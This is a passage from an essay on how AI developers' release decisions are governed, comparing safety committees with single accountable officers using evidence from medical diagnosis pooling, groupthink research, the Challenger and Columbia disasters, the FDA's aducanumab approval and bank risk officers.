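In 1992, Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's conclusion to correlated votes, showing that a majority can still be right more often than a single voter if the average correlation is low enough. The limit matters because some patterns of shared error make a majority less accurate than its members. For example, three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cara, might make mistakes only in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs wrong on a different 10% of models. Each reviewer would then be wrong on 20% of models, but the majority would be wrong on 30%, because the two who are wrong always outvote the third.

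### What happens when doctors' judgements are pooled

Medicine offers a good test because researchers can compare many doctors' diagnoses of the same case with what the patient turned out to have. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) used 16,813 readings of mammograms by 101 radiologists and 4,320 skin cancer diagnoses by 40 dermatologists. The doctors had worked separately, so the researchers formed artificial groups from their answers and took either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's.

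Groups of doctors could do better than their best member, but only if the members were about equally accurate, according to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study. If their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor. This held for groups of different sizes.

An earlier analysis of the same mammograms, *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015), gives a better idea of how large the gains can be. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of patients with cancer for further tests, along with 33.6% of those without it. Depending on how many votes they required for a recall, groups of five could either catch 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms, or cut false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers. Gains levelled off at around nine members.

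By the binomial formula, five fully independent readers with the same average error rates, deciding by simple majority, would catch about 91% of cancers while raising false alarms for only about 21% of healthy patients. The real groups did worse, even though their members never spoke to each other. The most likely reason is that some mammograms mislead most radiologists. Keeping reviewers apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but the same case can still mislead many of them.

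*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) also found that combining just two doctors' answers to online teaching cases improved accuracy. The Hospitalist reported that individual doctors were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field, so a developer should be cautious about assuming that one expert will always outperform several capable generalists.

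Mammogram reading is also a real example of the two-key trade-off. *Double-reading mammograms may not be better* summarises a study at the Medical College of Wisconsin in which pairs of radiologists read 79 mammograms. Their detection rate improved by 8% to 14% on average, but their false-positive rate rose by 4% to 10%. In some pairs, false positives increased much more than detections.

AI developers can't apply these results directly. The medical researchers had hundreds of answers from each doctor's group and knew which patients had cancer, so they could measure accuracy and set a suitable threshold. A developer makes far fewer go/no-go decisions and may never learn which ones were wrong, so it can't easily tell whether its reviewers are equally accurate or whether 20% is close to their true error rate.

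Majority voting depends on members being similarly accurate, which also creates a problem for a committee of specialists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous flaw in one field. The specialist in that field has a 90% chance of spotting it, while two colleagues from other fields have a 30% chance each. If stopping the model takes a majority of the three, they stop it only 47% of the time, because the other two often outvote the specialist. If any one of them can stop it, the figure rises to 95%. But if each member also wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, letting any one of them stop a model blocks 27% of safe models, compared with about 3% under majority voting. Giving everyone an equal vote on everything therefore fits poorly with choosing members for their specialist knowledge. It may make more sense to let each specialist block a model over flaws in their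 own field.

### Why a committee that only advises may not reduce errors

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a project doesn't go ahead if too few committee members approve it. An advisory committee can't block a project, so its effect depends on what the officer does with its advice.

In a variant of the first example, a committee of five advises by majority vote, and an officer of the same quality forms an independent view and then decides.

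| What the officer does | False go | False stop | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the committee | 20% | 20% | 2.18 |
| Always follows the committee | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.63 |
| Proceeds if either the officer or the committee is in favour | 25% | 1.2% | 2.47 |
| Proceeds only if both are in favour | 1.2% | 25% | 0.34 |

The third row describes an officer who welcomes the committee's support but overrules its objections. This is worse than having no committee, because a dangerous model has two chances to be approved. An officer under commercial pressure could fall into this habit without deciding to ignore safety advice. OpenAI's published framework would allow this, though that doesn't mean the chief executive works this way.

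The arrangement in the last row has almost the lowest loss in any of these calculations, but its committee does more than advise, because it can stop the model from going ahead by refusing. On a strict reading, Anthropic's joint approval works similarly, with one other person in place of the committee.

Even an officer who takes a committee's advice seriously can lose much of its value if it arrives as a single recommendation. In the example, a 3–2 vote in favour leaves the odds of danger at 1 to 36, while a 5–0 vote leaves them at 1 to 9,216. A memo that reports only "the committee recommends release" would read the same in both cases, and OpenAI's rules would allow such a memo. The count is informative only if members form their views separately, before social pressure can push them to agree.

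An officer might try to get around this by listening to whichever adviser seems most certain. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested that approach by pairing people who never met and taking the more confident one's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right. On questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair would have done alone, because people were more confident in answers that many others shared, whether or not those answers were correct. So if a flawed evaluation has misled most of a safety committee, the most confident member is likely to be one of those it misled.

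## How safety committees fail, and what reduces it

Counting approvals works best when members judge a model separately, but most safety committees discuss it before they decide. During the discussion, members may keep their doubts to themselves or fail to mention a fact that only one of them knows. They may also demand proof that a model is dangerous when they should ask for evidence that it is safe. Even if a committee avoids these problems and gives good advice, the person it advises may be free to ignore it.

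### Groupthink

The American psychologist Irving Janis studied foreign-policy disasters such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba to learn how capable advisers had agreed on such poor plans. He first published his explanation, groupthink, in 1971. He argued that in a close-knit group, the wish for unanimity can become stronger than the wish to assess the alternatives realistically. Members then censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some members, whom Janis called "mindguards", shield the group from unwelcome information.

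Janis thought that groupthink required a fairly cohesive group. It was more likely if the group was also cut off from outsiders, had a leader who pushed a favourite option, lacked a methodical procedure, or was under stress. A safety committee at an AI company could easily meet most of these conditions in the week before a launch. Its members work together, can't discuss the model with outsiders, and know when the chief executive wants to launch.

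Groupthink theory is well known but little tested. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) found that no study had tested the whole theory and none had produced results wholly consistent with it. Most of the support came from case studies of decisions that had already failed. Without successful decisions for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether groups that chose well had behaved the same way.

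Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more sympathetic to the theory but reported similar problems. In 11 laboratory studies, he found little support for the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. In several of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. People who know each other may also be better at sharing what they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups solve a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups containing people who knew each other did best when members had different clues. A company therefore has little reason to break up a committee just because its members get on well.

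The evidence about leaders is stronger. In most of the experiments Esser reviewed, groups with directive leaders considered fewer solutions or mentioned fewer facts. In one, by Carrie Leana, groups whose leader stated a preference early tended to adopt it, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. If a safety committee behaves like this, several members may support a unanimous recommendation they wouldn't have made on their own.

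Aldag and Fuller point out that part of this result is true almost by definition, since a group whose leader discourages alternatives will consider fewer of them. The experiments also used students working on invented or simulated problems, but they are still a reason to check the order of speaking in a committee's minutes. If the chair's opinion comes first and no objection is recorded after it, the minutes don't show whether the others agreed or gave up.

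### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can make a bad decision even if everyone speaks freely. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains how this can happen when each member knows only part of the evidence. Its example involves two unnamed options, but it fits a safety committee well.

Suppose there are seven reasons to hold a model back and four to release it, all equally strong. All three reviewers know the four reasons to release it from the summary they read. They also share one reason to hold it back, and each knows two more that the others don't. For instance, one may know that a round of tests ended early, and another that the monitoring system was down for part of the trial.

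| | Reasons to hold back | Reasons to release | Which way the evidence points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What each reviewer knows | 1 shared + 2 of their own = 3 | 4 shared | Release |
| What the three know together | 1 shared + 6 unshared = 7 | 4 shared | Hold back |

If the reviewers vote without discussion, they will release the model unanimously. Discussion should correct this mistake, because each reviewer can share two facts that the others don't know. But a fact that three people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows, because any of the three can mention it.

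Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A shared fact then comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time and an unshared one 30% of the time. On average, the committee hears 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 reasons to release the model and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 reasons to hold it back, so a clear case for holding back looks almost evenly balanced. If the same six unshared facts are spread across six reviewers, shared facts come up 88% of the time, and the committee hears 3.5 reasons to release and 2.7 to hold back. Stasser and Titus also expected people to bring up mainly the facts that supported their existing preference, which would tilt the discussion further towards release.

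They tested the idea on students who read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member got all the information. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, although together the members had enough information to see that A was best.

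| What members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Different parts, mostly favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Different parts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information, but the discussions still mostly reinforced what people already thought. Where the information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members to 75% during the discussion. Afterwards, members remembered more good things about the winner than before, but no more of its faults.

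Later experiments have repeatedly found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different information than when they all had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups also spent a greater proportion of their discussion on shared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

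These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers deliberately distributed the facts so that each person would be misled. Nobody knows how often the evidence about a frontier model is distributed that way. But companies choose safety committee members from different specialties because they know different things, and the problem arises only in groups like that. It is a bad sign when a committee discusses the summary without adding anything to it.

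### Having to prove the danger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The night before the launch, the engineers who knew the joint best had recommended against it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) used testimony from both sides to reconstruct how that recommendation changed.

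On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be well below freezing. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past some of them. At 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol explained its concerns by telephone to the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and thought the shuttle programme's manager should know. Stanley Reinartz, another Marshall manager on the call, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to take the matter to the programme's manager.

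A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold O-rings would be harder and might seal too slowly, as if a brick rather than a sponge were being pushed into a crack. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him.

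George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the data didn't change the existing case for flying. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty.

Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, opened the private discussion by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, tried again to explain the danger. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from earlier flights, but both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present decided among themselves, and Kilminster rejoined the call and read out the reasons for launching. By Boisjoly's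 account, nobody polled the engineers and none of them had spoken in favour.

Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, its managers had found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that they could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the six joints of that kind on Challenger's boosters held even on that flight.

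The evidence was the same before and after the private discussion. Nobody had flown in such cold, and nobody could calculate what it would do. That uncertainty is a reason to wait if the engineers have to show that a launch is safe, but it doesn't help them if they have to show that it is dangerous. NASA officials said they had questioned the recommendation because the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had a point, but weak data was a poor reason to go ahead when the seal's failure could kill the crew.

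Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating what it had said an hour earlier, because Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch against its advice. A safety committee that can block a model could lose that power in the same way, by accepting that it has to prove its case. Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt "slightly off" couldn't quantify their concern.

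The easiest remedy is to decide in advance what happens when evidence is missing. For one kind of alarm, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee could do the same for a whole model by asking at the start of every meeting what evidence shows the model is safe enough and, if no one can answer, recording that as a reason to wait.

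Esser lists Challenger among ten confirmed cases of groupthink. In an earlier study, he and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the Commission's report and found twice as many consistent with groupthink as against it. Aldag and Fuller weren't convinced, because none of the statements showed that the group was cohesive and the study had no good decision to compare with Challenger. Groupthink also doesn't fit Boisjoly and Thompson well, because they objected as forcefully as they could. Merely encouraging people to speak up would have drawn nothing new from them.

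### Getting used to a warning sign

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the mistake developed over years through what she called the normalization of deviance. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and came to expect it on later flights. By January 1986, they accepted damage that the original design didn't allow for. In her account, the people in the teleconference were mostly following NASA's rules, including the expectation that engineers support their objections with numbers.

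The Commission had noticed part of this, finding that managers at NASA and Thiokol "came to accept" the seal problems as a tolerable risk (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, but Mulloy, the manager responsible for the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who approved the final launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

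A better meeting on 27 January might have saved the crew if the main problem was the reversed burden of proof. But if Vaughan is right, the people at that meeting would still have started from a standard that had slipped over several years. The two explanations are compatible and the events support both, but only Vaughan's explains why a committee also needs to look at its earlier decisions. An AI developer might release one model with a gap in its monitoring, see no incident, and find it easier to accept the same gap in the next one. No single review would look reckless, and the pattern would show only in a list of every exception the committee has allowed, so it is worth giving members that list at each review.

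NASA repeated several of these mistakes in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing during launch on 16 January. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers didn't pursue the requests, partly because nobody had shown that the images were essential. Without them, the engineers couldn't show how bad the damage was. The Mission Management Team, which was responsible for the shuttle in flight, met only five times in 16 days, though NASA's rules called for daily meetings. *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

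The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had again had to prove the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In 1985, Mulloy managed the boosters and could also waive the launch constraint. Under the Board's proposal, he would have had to persuade someone with no stake in launching on time.

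NASA later set up such an authority, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. This is very weak evidence that the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²² ≈ 68%. NASA had also changed the foam, the inspections and much else. The better argument for the authority is that it removes a conflict of interest that was present before both accidents.

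For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a small group that controls the capability thresholds and safeguard standards and alone can grant exceptions. It would need its own budget, and its members' bonuses shouldn't depend on release dates. The group would stop people who want to release a model from changing the standards, even if someone else decided whether the model goes ahead.

### Good advice that the decider sets aside

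In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside experts about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease made by Biogen. Biogen had run two large trials with the same design and stopped both in 2019, when an early analysis predicted failure. Fuller data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

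Eight of the committee's eleven members voted that the successful trial, taken alone, did not give strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted that it did, and two were uncertain. Ten voted that the trial could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness in light of everything else they had seen, and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug on 7 June 2021, and three of the committee's members resigned within days.

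The FDA acknowledged that the trials left uncertainty about whether patients benefited, and it didn't claim that the committee had misread them. Instead it used a different legal route, accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it affects a biological marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA judged this sufficient for a disease with few treatments, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

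An agency can legitimately disagree with its advisers, and one that always followed its committee would have handed over the decision. The problem was that the committee had never considered whether reducing amyloid plaques was likely to help patients, which was the question the approval depended on. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told members that the agency wasn't using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so they didn't vote on that question.

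A safety committee could be in the same position. It might advise that a model's safeguards are too weak for general release, then learn that the chief executive has approved the model because rivals already offer something similar. If the reason for a decision changes after the committee has given its advice, the committee should consider the new reason before the model proceeds. The decision-maker can still overrule the committee, but only after hearing its response to that reason.

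The public vote didn't stop the approval, but it mattered later because doctors, journalists and members of Congress could see that the agency had departed from its experts' advice. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue the drug. An AI company's internal committee gets no comparable outside scrutiny unless someone outside management, such as the board, sees its advice.

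### When the person advised chooses the advisers

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and decides after a year whether to reappoint each one. This could weaken the group's advice even if nobody tells members what to say. A chief executive will tend to choose people whose judgement they trust, often people who have agreed with them before, and the members can guess which advice will be welcome. Esser reports that the political scientist Paul 't Hart found this kind of "anticipatory compliance" in the Iran–Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales in which Ronald Reagan's advisers acted on what they thought he wanted.

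The FDA also chooses its own advisers, yet they voted against a drug that the agency's officials clearly favoured. They risked little by disagreeing because they had careers elsewhere, served part-time and voted in public. Members of the SAG are leaders within OpenAI, and they advise a chief executive who has authority over their jobs. Changing who appoints them would therefore help less than it might seem if their pay and promotion still depended on the chief executive. A company could have its board appoint the committee and include at least a few members who work elsewhere.

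This failure is hard to recognise from outside. A committee that has never recommended against a release may be compliant, or teams may respect it so much that they fix their models before the review. An assessor would learn more from whether the committee's questions have ever changed a plan, and from what happened to the members who asked them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking members to write down their views before the discussion, a popular remedy, preserves the independent judgements that make a vote informative, but it doesn't solve the problem of unshared facts. Stasser and Titus's participants privately recorded their preferences and listed everything they could remember about the candidates before the discussion. The experimenters didn't pass the lists around, and the groups still chose badly. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* summarises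 later research in which trying to recall the relevant information before a meeting made people more likely to mention what only they knew, so the evidence on private preparation is mixed.

The content of members' notes probably matters more than the act of writing them. A note that contains only "release" or "hold back" gives the others a position to argue with, while a note of what the member has seen gives them information they may lack. Before anyone speaks, each member could send round the two or three facts that most affect their judgement, along with an estimate of the risk. Nobody would then have to remember to raise an unshared fact in the meeting. People would still tend to give less weight to new facts that contradict their preference.

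Experiments on directive leaders suggest that the leader should speak last, but they compared whole styles of leadership, and most didn't isolate the order of speaking. The rule takes almost no effort to follow, so it is worth adopting on modest evidence. It should also cover powerful people outside the committee. Hardy didn't work for Lund's company, but Lund testified that Hardy's reaction to his recommendation had made him wonder what he had missed.

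Committees can also ask someone to argue against the majority, which seems better than nothing. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than free discussion but caused more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that another structured form of advocacy brought out more information than unstructured discussion.

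Someone who really disagrees is probably more useful than someone playing devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared the two in experiments published in 2001. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. A devil's advocate sometimes led people to produce new arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they knew the advocate was playing a role. A company can find out before the meeting who has doubts about a model and make sure they attend.

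A committee may need more than one dissenter to reach the right decision. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the seven groups that found the best candidate when information was split among members all happened to include at least two people who favoured that candidate from the start. Disagreement between supporters of the two weaker candidates didn't help. Seven groups are too few to support a firm rule, but they give a committee with only one sceptic some reason to look for a second.

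Recorded votes and minority reports have less experimental support. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, which Esser summarises. In the first, groups whose members expected to answer for the decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and made less risky choices. In the second, groups of men showed similar effects but groups of women did not. Recorded votes should also reduce diffusion of responsibility, though they may make members defend positions they would otherwise have changed. Taking a first vote privately and recording only the final one would reduce that risk.

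The main argument for minority reports is what happens without them, as in the Challenger launch. The officials who approved it never saw Thiokol's original written recommendation against launching, and didn't know that the company's engineers still objected after their managers changed course. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, said the reporting chain hadn't required him to pass the concerns on. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. A minority-report rule would send any written objection to the final decider, unedited and under the objector's name. That night, this would have required only a one-page fax, and a fax machine was already in use.

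## How a single officer fails, and what reduces it

An objection that reaches the person making the final decision unedited only helps if that person is at work, has time to read it and is free to act on it. Any company with an accountable officer therefore runs key-person risk, the risk of harm when a function depends on one person. The officer may be away, have too much to do, make a mistake that nobody catches, give in to a superior, or lose the job.

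### Absence

Officers fall ill, go on holiday and resign. If nobody else has the authority to act, either the decision is delayed or someone makes it without authority, and a team with a launch date will be tempted not to wait.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approver, including a deputy, is unavailable on 12% of working days, or about 30 days a year, and that absences are independent.

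| Arrangement | Days on which nobody can approve a model |
| --- | --- |
| One officer, no deputy | 12% |
| One officer with a deputy | 1.4% |
| Two-key rule, no deputies | 23% |
| Two-key rule, a deputy for each person | 2.9% |

A two-key rule catches more of the dangerous models than a single officer does, but it almost doubles the chance that someone needed for the decision is away. Deputies remove most of this problem, though less of it than the table suggests, because people tend to take holidays at the same time.

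A deputy needs the same access to evidence as the officer and should attend reviews, so that the deputy isn't reading about a model for the first time on the day they have to decide. This takes up a second senior person's time. Teams could also wait until a strict officer goes on holiday and take the model to a more lenient deputy. A company can limit this by barring the deputy from approving a model the officer has refused unless the evidence has changed.

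If the deputy is away too, a fail-closed rule makes the new model wait. Besides causing delay, this may keep a less safe model in use, for instance when the new one fixes a flaw that users have found. It therefore makes sense to let staff withdraw a model, or return to an earlier approved version, without the officer's signature. OpenAI carried out a rollback in April 2025, when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o.

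A long vacancy is worse than a holiday because an acting officer who hopes to get the job permanently has a strong reason to please whoever makes the appointment. A company could therefore get a compliant officer by keeping the post "temporarily" filled for a year. Requiring the board to appoint someone permanently within a set time, perhaps 90 days, would reduce this risk but make the search more hurried. The departing officer should also leave a list of unresolved doubts and of any conditions attached to earlier approvals, so that the successor knows to enforce those conditions.

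Outsiders can check whether a company publishes the name or title of the officer's deputy, and how long it takes to announce a new officer after one leaves. Anthropic's policy names no deputy for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and sets no limit on how long the post may stay empty.

### Overload

An overloaded officer can be hard to spot because the approvals still arrive on time. The officer has simply stopped reading past the summary.

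Anthropic expects the RSO to approve models, interpret the policy, review major contracts, make sure the safety work has enough resources and deal with reports of rule violations. In 2025 the RSO was also the company's chief science officer. One capable person with good staff might manage all this, but several of these jobs are likely to become urgent in the same week, just before a major launch.

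The pace of development makes the problem worse. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 IPO filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list many risks in such filings, so this isn't a forecast. But if the testers run short of time, the officer, who reads their work last, will probably have the least.

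The outward signs are that the officer holds other jobs and approves models very soon after the date of the test report. The remedy is to give the officer staff who can rerun a test, and to start the review period only when the evidence is complete. Launch dates will then slip when a team finishes its tests late. The officer could also pass small updates to the deputy, but someone has to judge which updates are small, and a mistake can keep a risky model from reaching the officer.

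### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An officer's blind spot carries over from one model review to the next. An officer who knows biology well but underrates signs of sabotage may look reliable for years if no incident follows. A committee can have the same blind spot, but a new member may eventually notice it.

The best protection is for the officer to write down, before the model proceeds, which evidence mattered most and why the most serious objection didn't change their mind. Colleagues can then look for errors in the reasoning, which they can't do with a bare approval. The note takes time to write, and lawyers will have a reason to make it vague because a court may later order the company to hand it over. Outsiders can look at whether a named person gives reasons for a release or the announcement contains only "we believe".

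Reasons only help if someone who can object reads them. Anthropic promises to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose to send their complaints to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on all complaints, and prompt notice of any the company substantiates that involve a material safety risk.

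This is a useful check on misconduct but a limited one on poor judgement, because an RSO who follows every step and reaches the wrong conclusion hasn't broken the policy. The rule doesn't prevent the RSO from also receiving a complaint about their own conduct, and it doesn't specify who investigates. It guarantees a recipient on the board only for complaints about the RSO. An employee who thinks the chief executive has broken the policy has no such guarantee, even though the chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports together.

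### When the chief executive is the officer

The chief executive rarely needs to threaten the officer to put pressure on them. The chief executive usually influences the officer's pay, budget and next job, and can make a refusal unpleasant just by asking every morning when the review will be finished.

If the officer reports to the chief executive, the two can disagree about whether to release a model, and one of them has to give way or take the matter to the board. Their disagreement is likely to leave some trace, such as emails, a meeting or a second draft of the report. If the chief executive is the officer, the same person weighs the revenue from a release and accepts the residual risk. If that person puts revenue first, there is no refusal for the board to find afterwards.

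OpenAI's rule allows either arrangement, because the chief executive can decide or designate someone else to. A designation means more the longer it lasts. If the chief executive can take the decision back for a single model, he still effectively decides on every model he cares about.

There are good arguments for making the chief executive the officer. Nobody else in management can overrule the chief executive, who also controls the staff and the money. Mathur reports that when Anthropic postponed training its next model, it also began moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work. An RSO could perhaps have refused to approve the training, but probably couldn't have reassigned those employees.

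That delay shows that a chief executive can put safety ahead of the schedule without an incident forcing them to. It is weaker evidence about what the same person would do with a finished model the day after a rival's launch, when holding back would hurt the company more and customers are waiting.

The remedies also differ. An officer who reports to the chief executive needs a way to reach the board directly. A chief executive already has one, so when the chief executive is the officer, someone else needs that access, such as the person who runs the tests. An outsider can check who sets the officer's pay, whether any of it depends on releases or revenue, and whether anyone below the chief executive has a published right to speak to the board alone.

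### What banks show about an officer's standing

The closest large body of evidence comes from banks, where a chief risk officer measures risks across the bank and tries to restrain the traders and executives who profit from taking them. Economists have studied whether banks with more powerful risk officers take fewer dangerous risks.

The best-known study is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which appeared in its final form in 2013. The 2012 manuscript examined 72 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. It used annual reports and shareholder documents to build an index of the strength of each company's risk management. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared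 with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board committee that oversaw risk. An alternative version of the index, described in an appendix, includes reporting to the board.

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, companies also tended to have lower tail risk the year after their index was higher, even when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies.

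In data on 74 companies from 2000 to 2008, the working paper by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. That is a large association, but the paper was an early version that hadn't been peer reviewed, and it measured tail risk differently, using the worst days for the whole stock market.

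It is hard to tell from such data whether powerful officers caused the lower risk. A bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that both this and a restraining effect were important, but very difficult to tell apart. Their further tests suggested that changes in caution couldn't explain the whole result. The index also combines the officer with the board committee, so it can't show how much the officer alone contributed.

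The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later created something closer to an experiment. It required publicly traded American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Those with between $10 billion and $50 billion needed only the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied. It also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds.

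The researchers found no significant effect from either the officer or the committee. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that adding an officer increased risk. Risk fell after the law passed, but they couldn't attribute the fall to the new posts.

These findings conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's less than they seem to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a risk officer if any executive had the word "risk" in their title, and they couldn't tell whether that person really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. They measured whether the post existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how important its holder was. A law requiring banks to hire a risk officer doesn't ensure that other executives will listen to that officer.

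Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise other studies, whose results are also mixed. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) after hiring a risk officer. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

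Direct access to the board may also do less than its supporters hope. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (2021) that creating a board risk committee didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable. Banks make money by taking risks, so a good officer or committee might correctly approve more of them.

An AI developer can't read much into the exact numbers, because a bad day for a bank's shares is very different from a catastrophe caused by a model, and a bank's risk officer doesn't usually have the final say over its business. But the studies suggest that creating the post is little protection by itself. There is encouraging evidence that it helps if the officer has high standing and access to the board, but researchers haven't firmly established that these cause the better results.

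Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and didn't strengthen it any faster. A board that expects a company to learn from a bad experience may therefore be wrong.

### Removal

A company can remove a strict officer without dismissing anyone. It can promote them, give their staff to other departments or divide their duties until nobody has all the relevant information.

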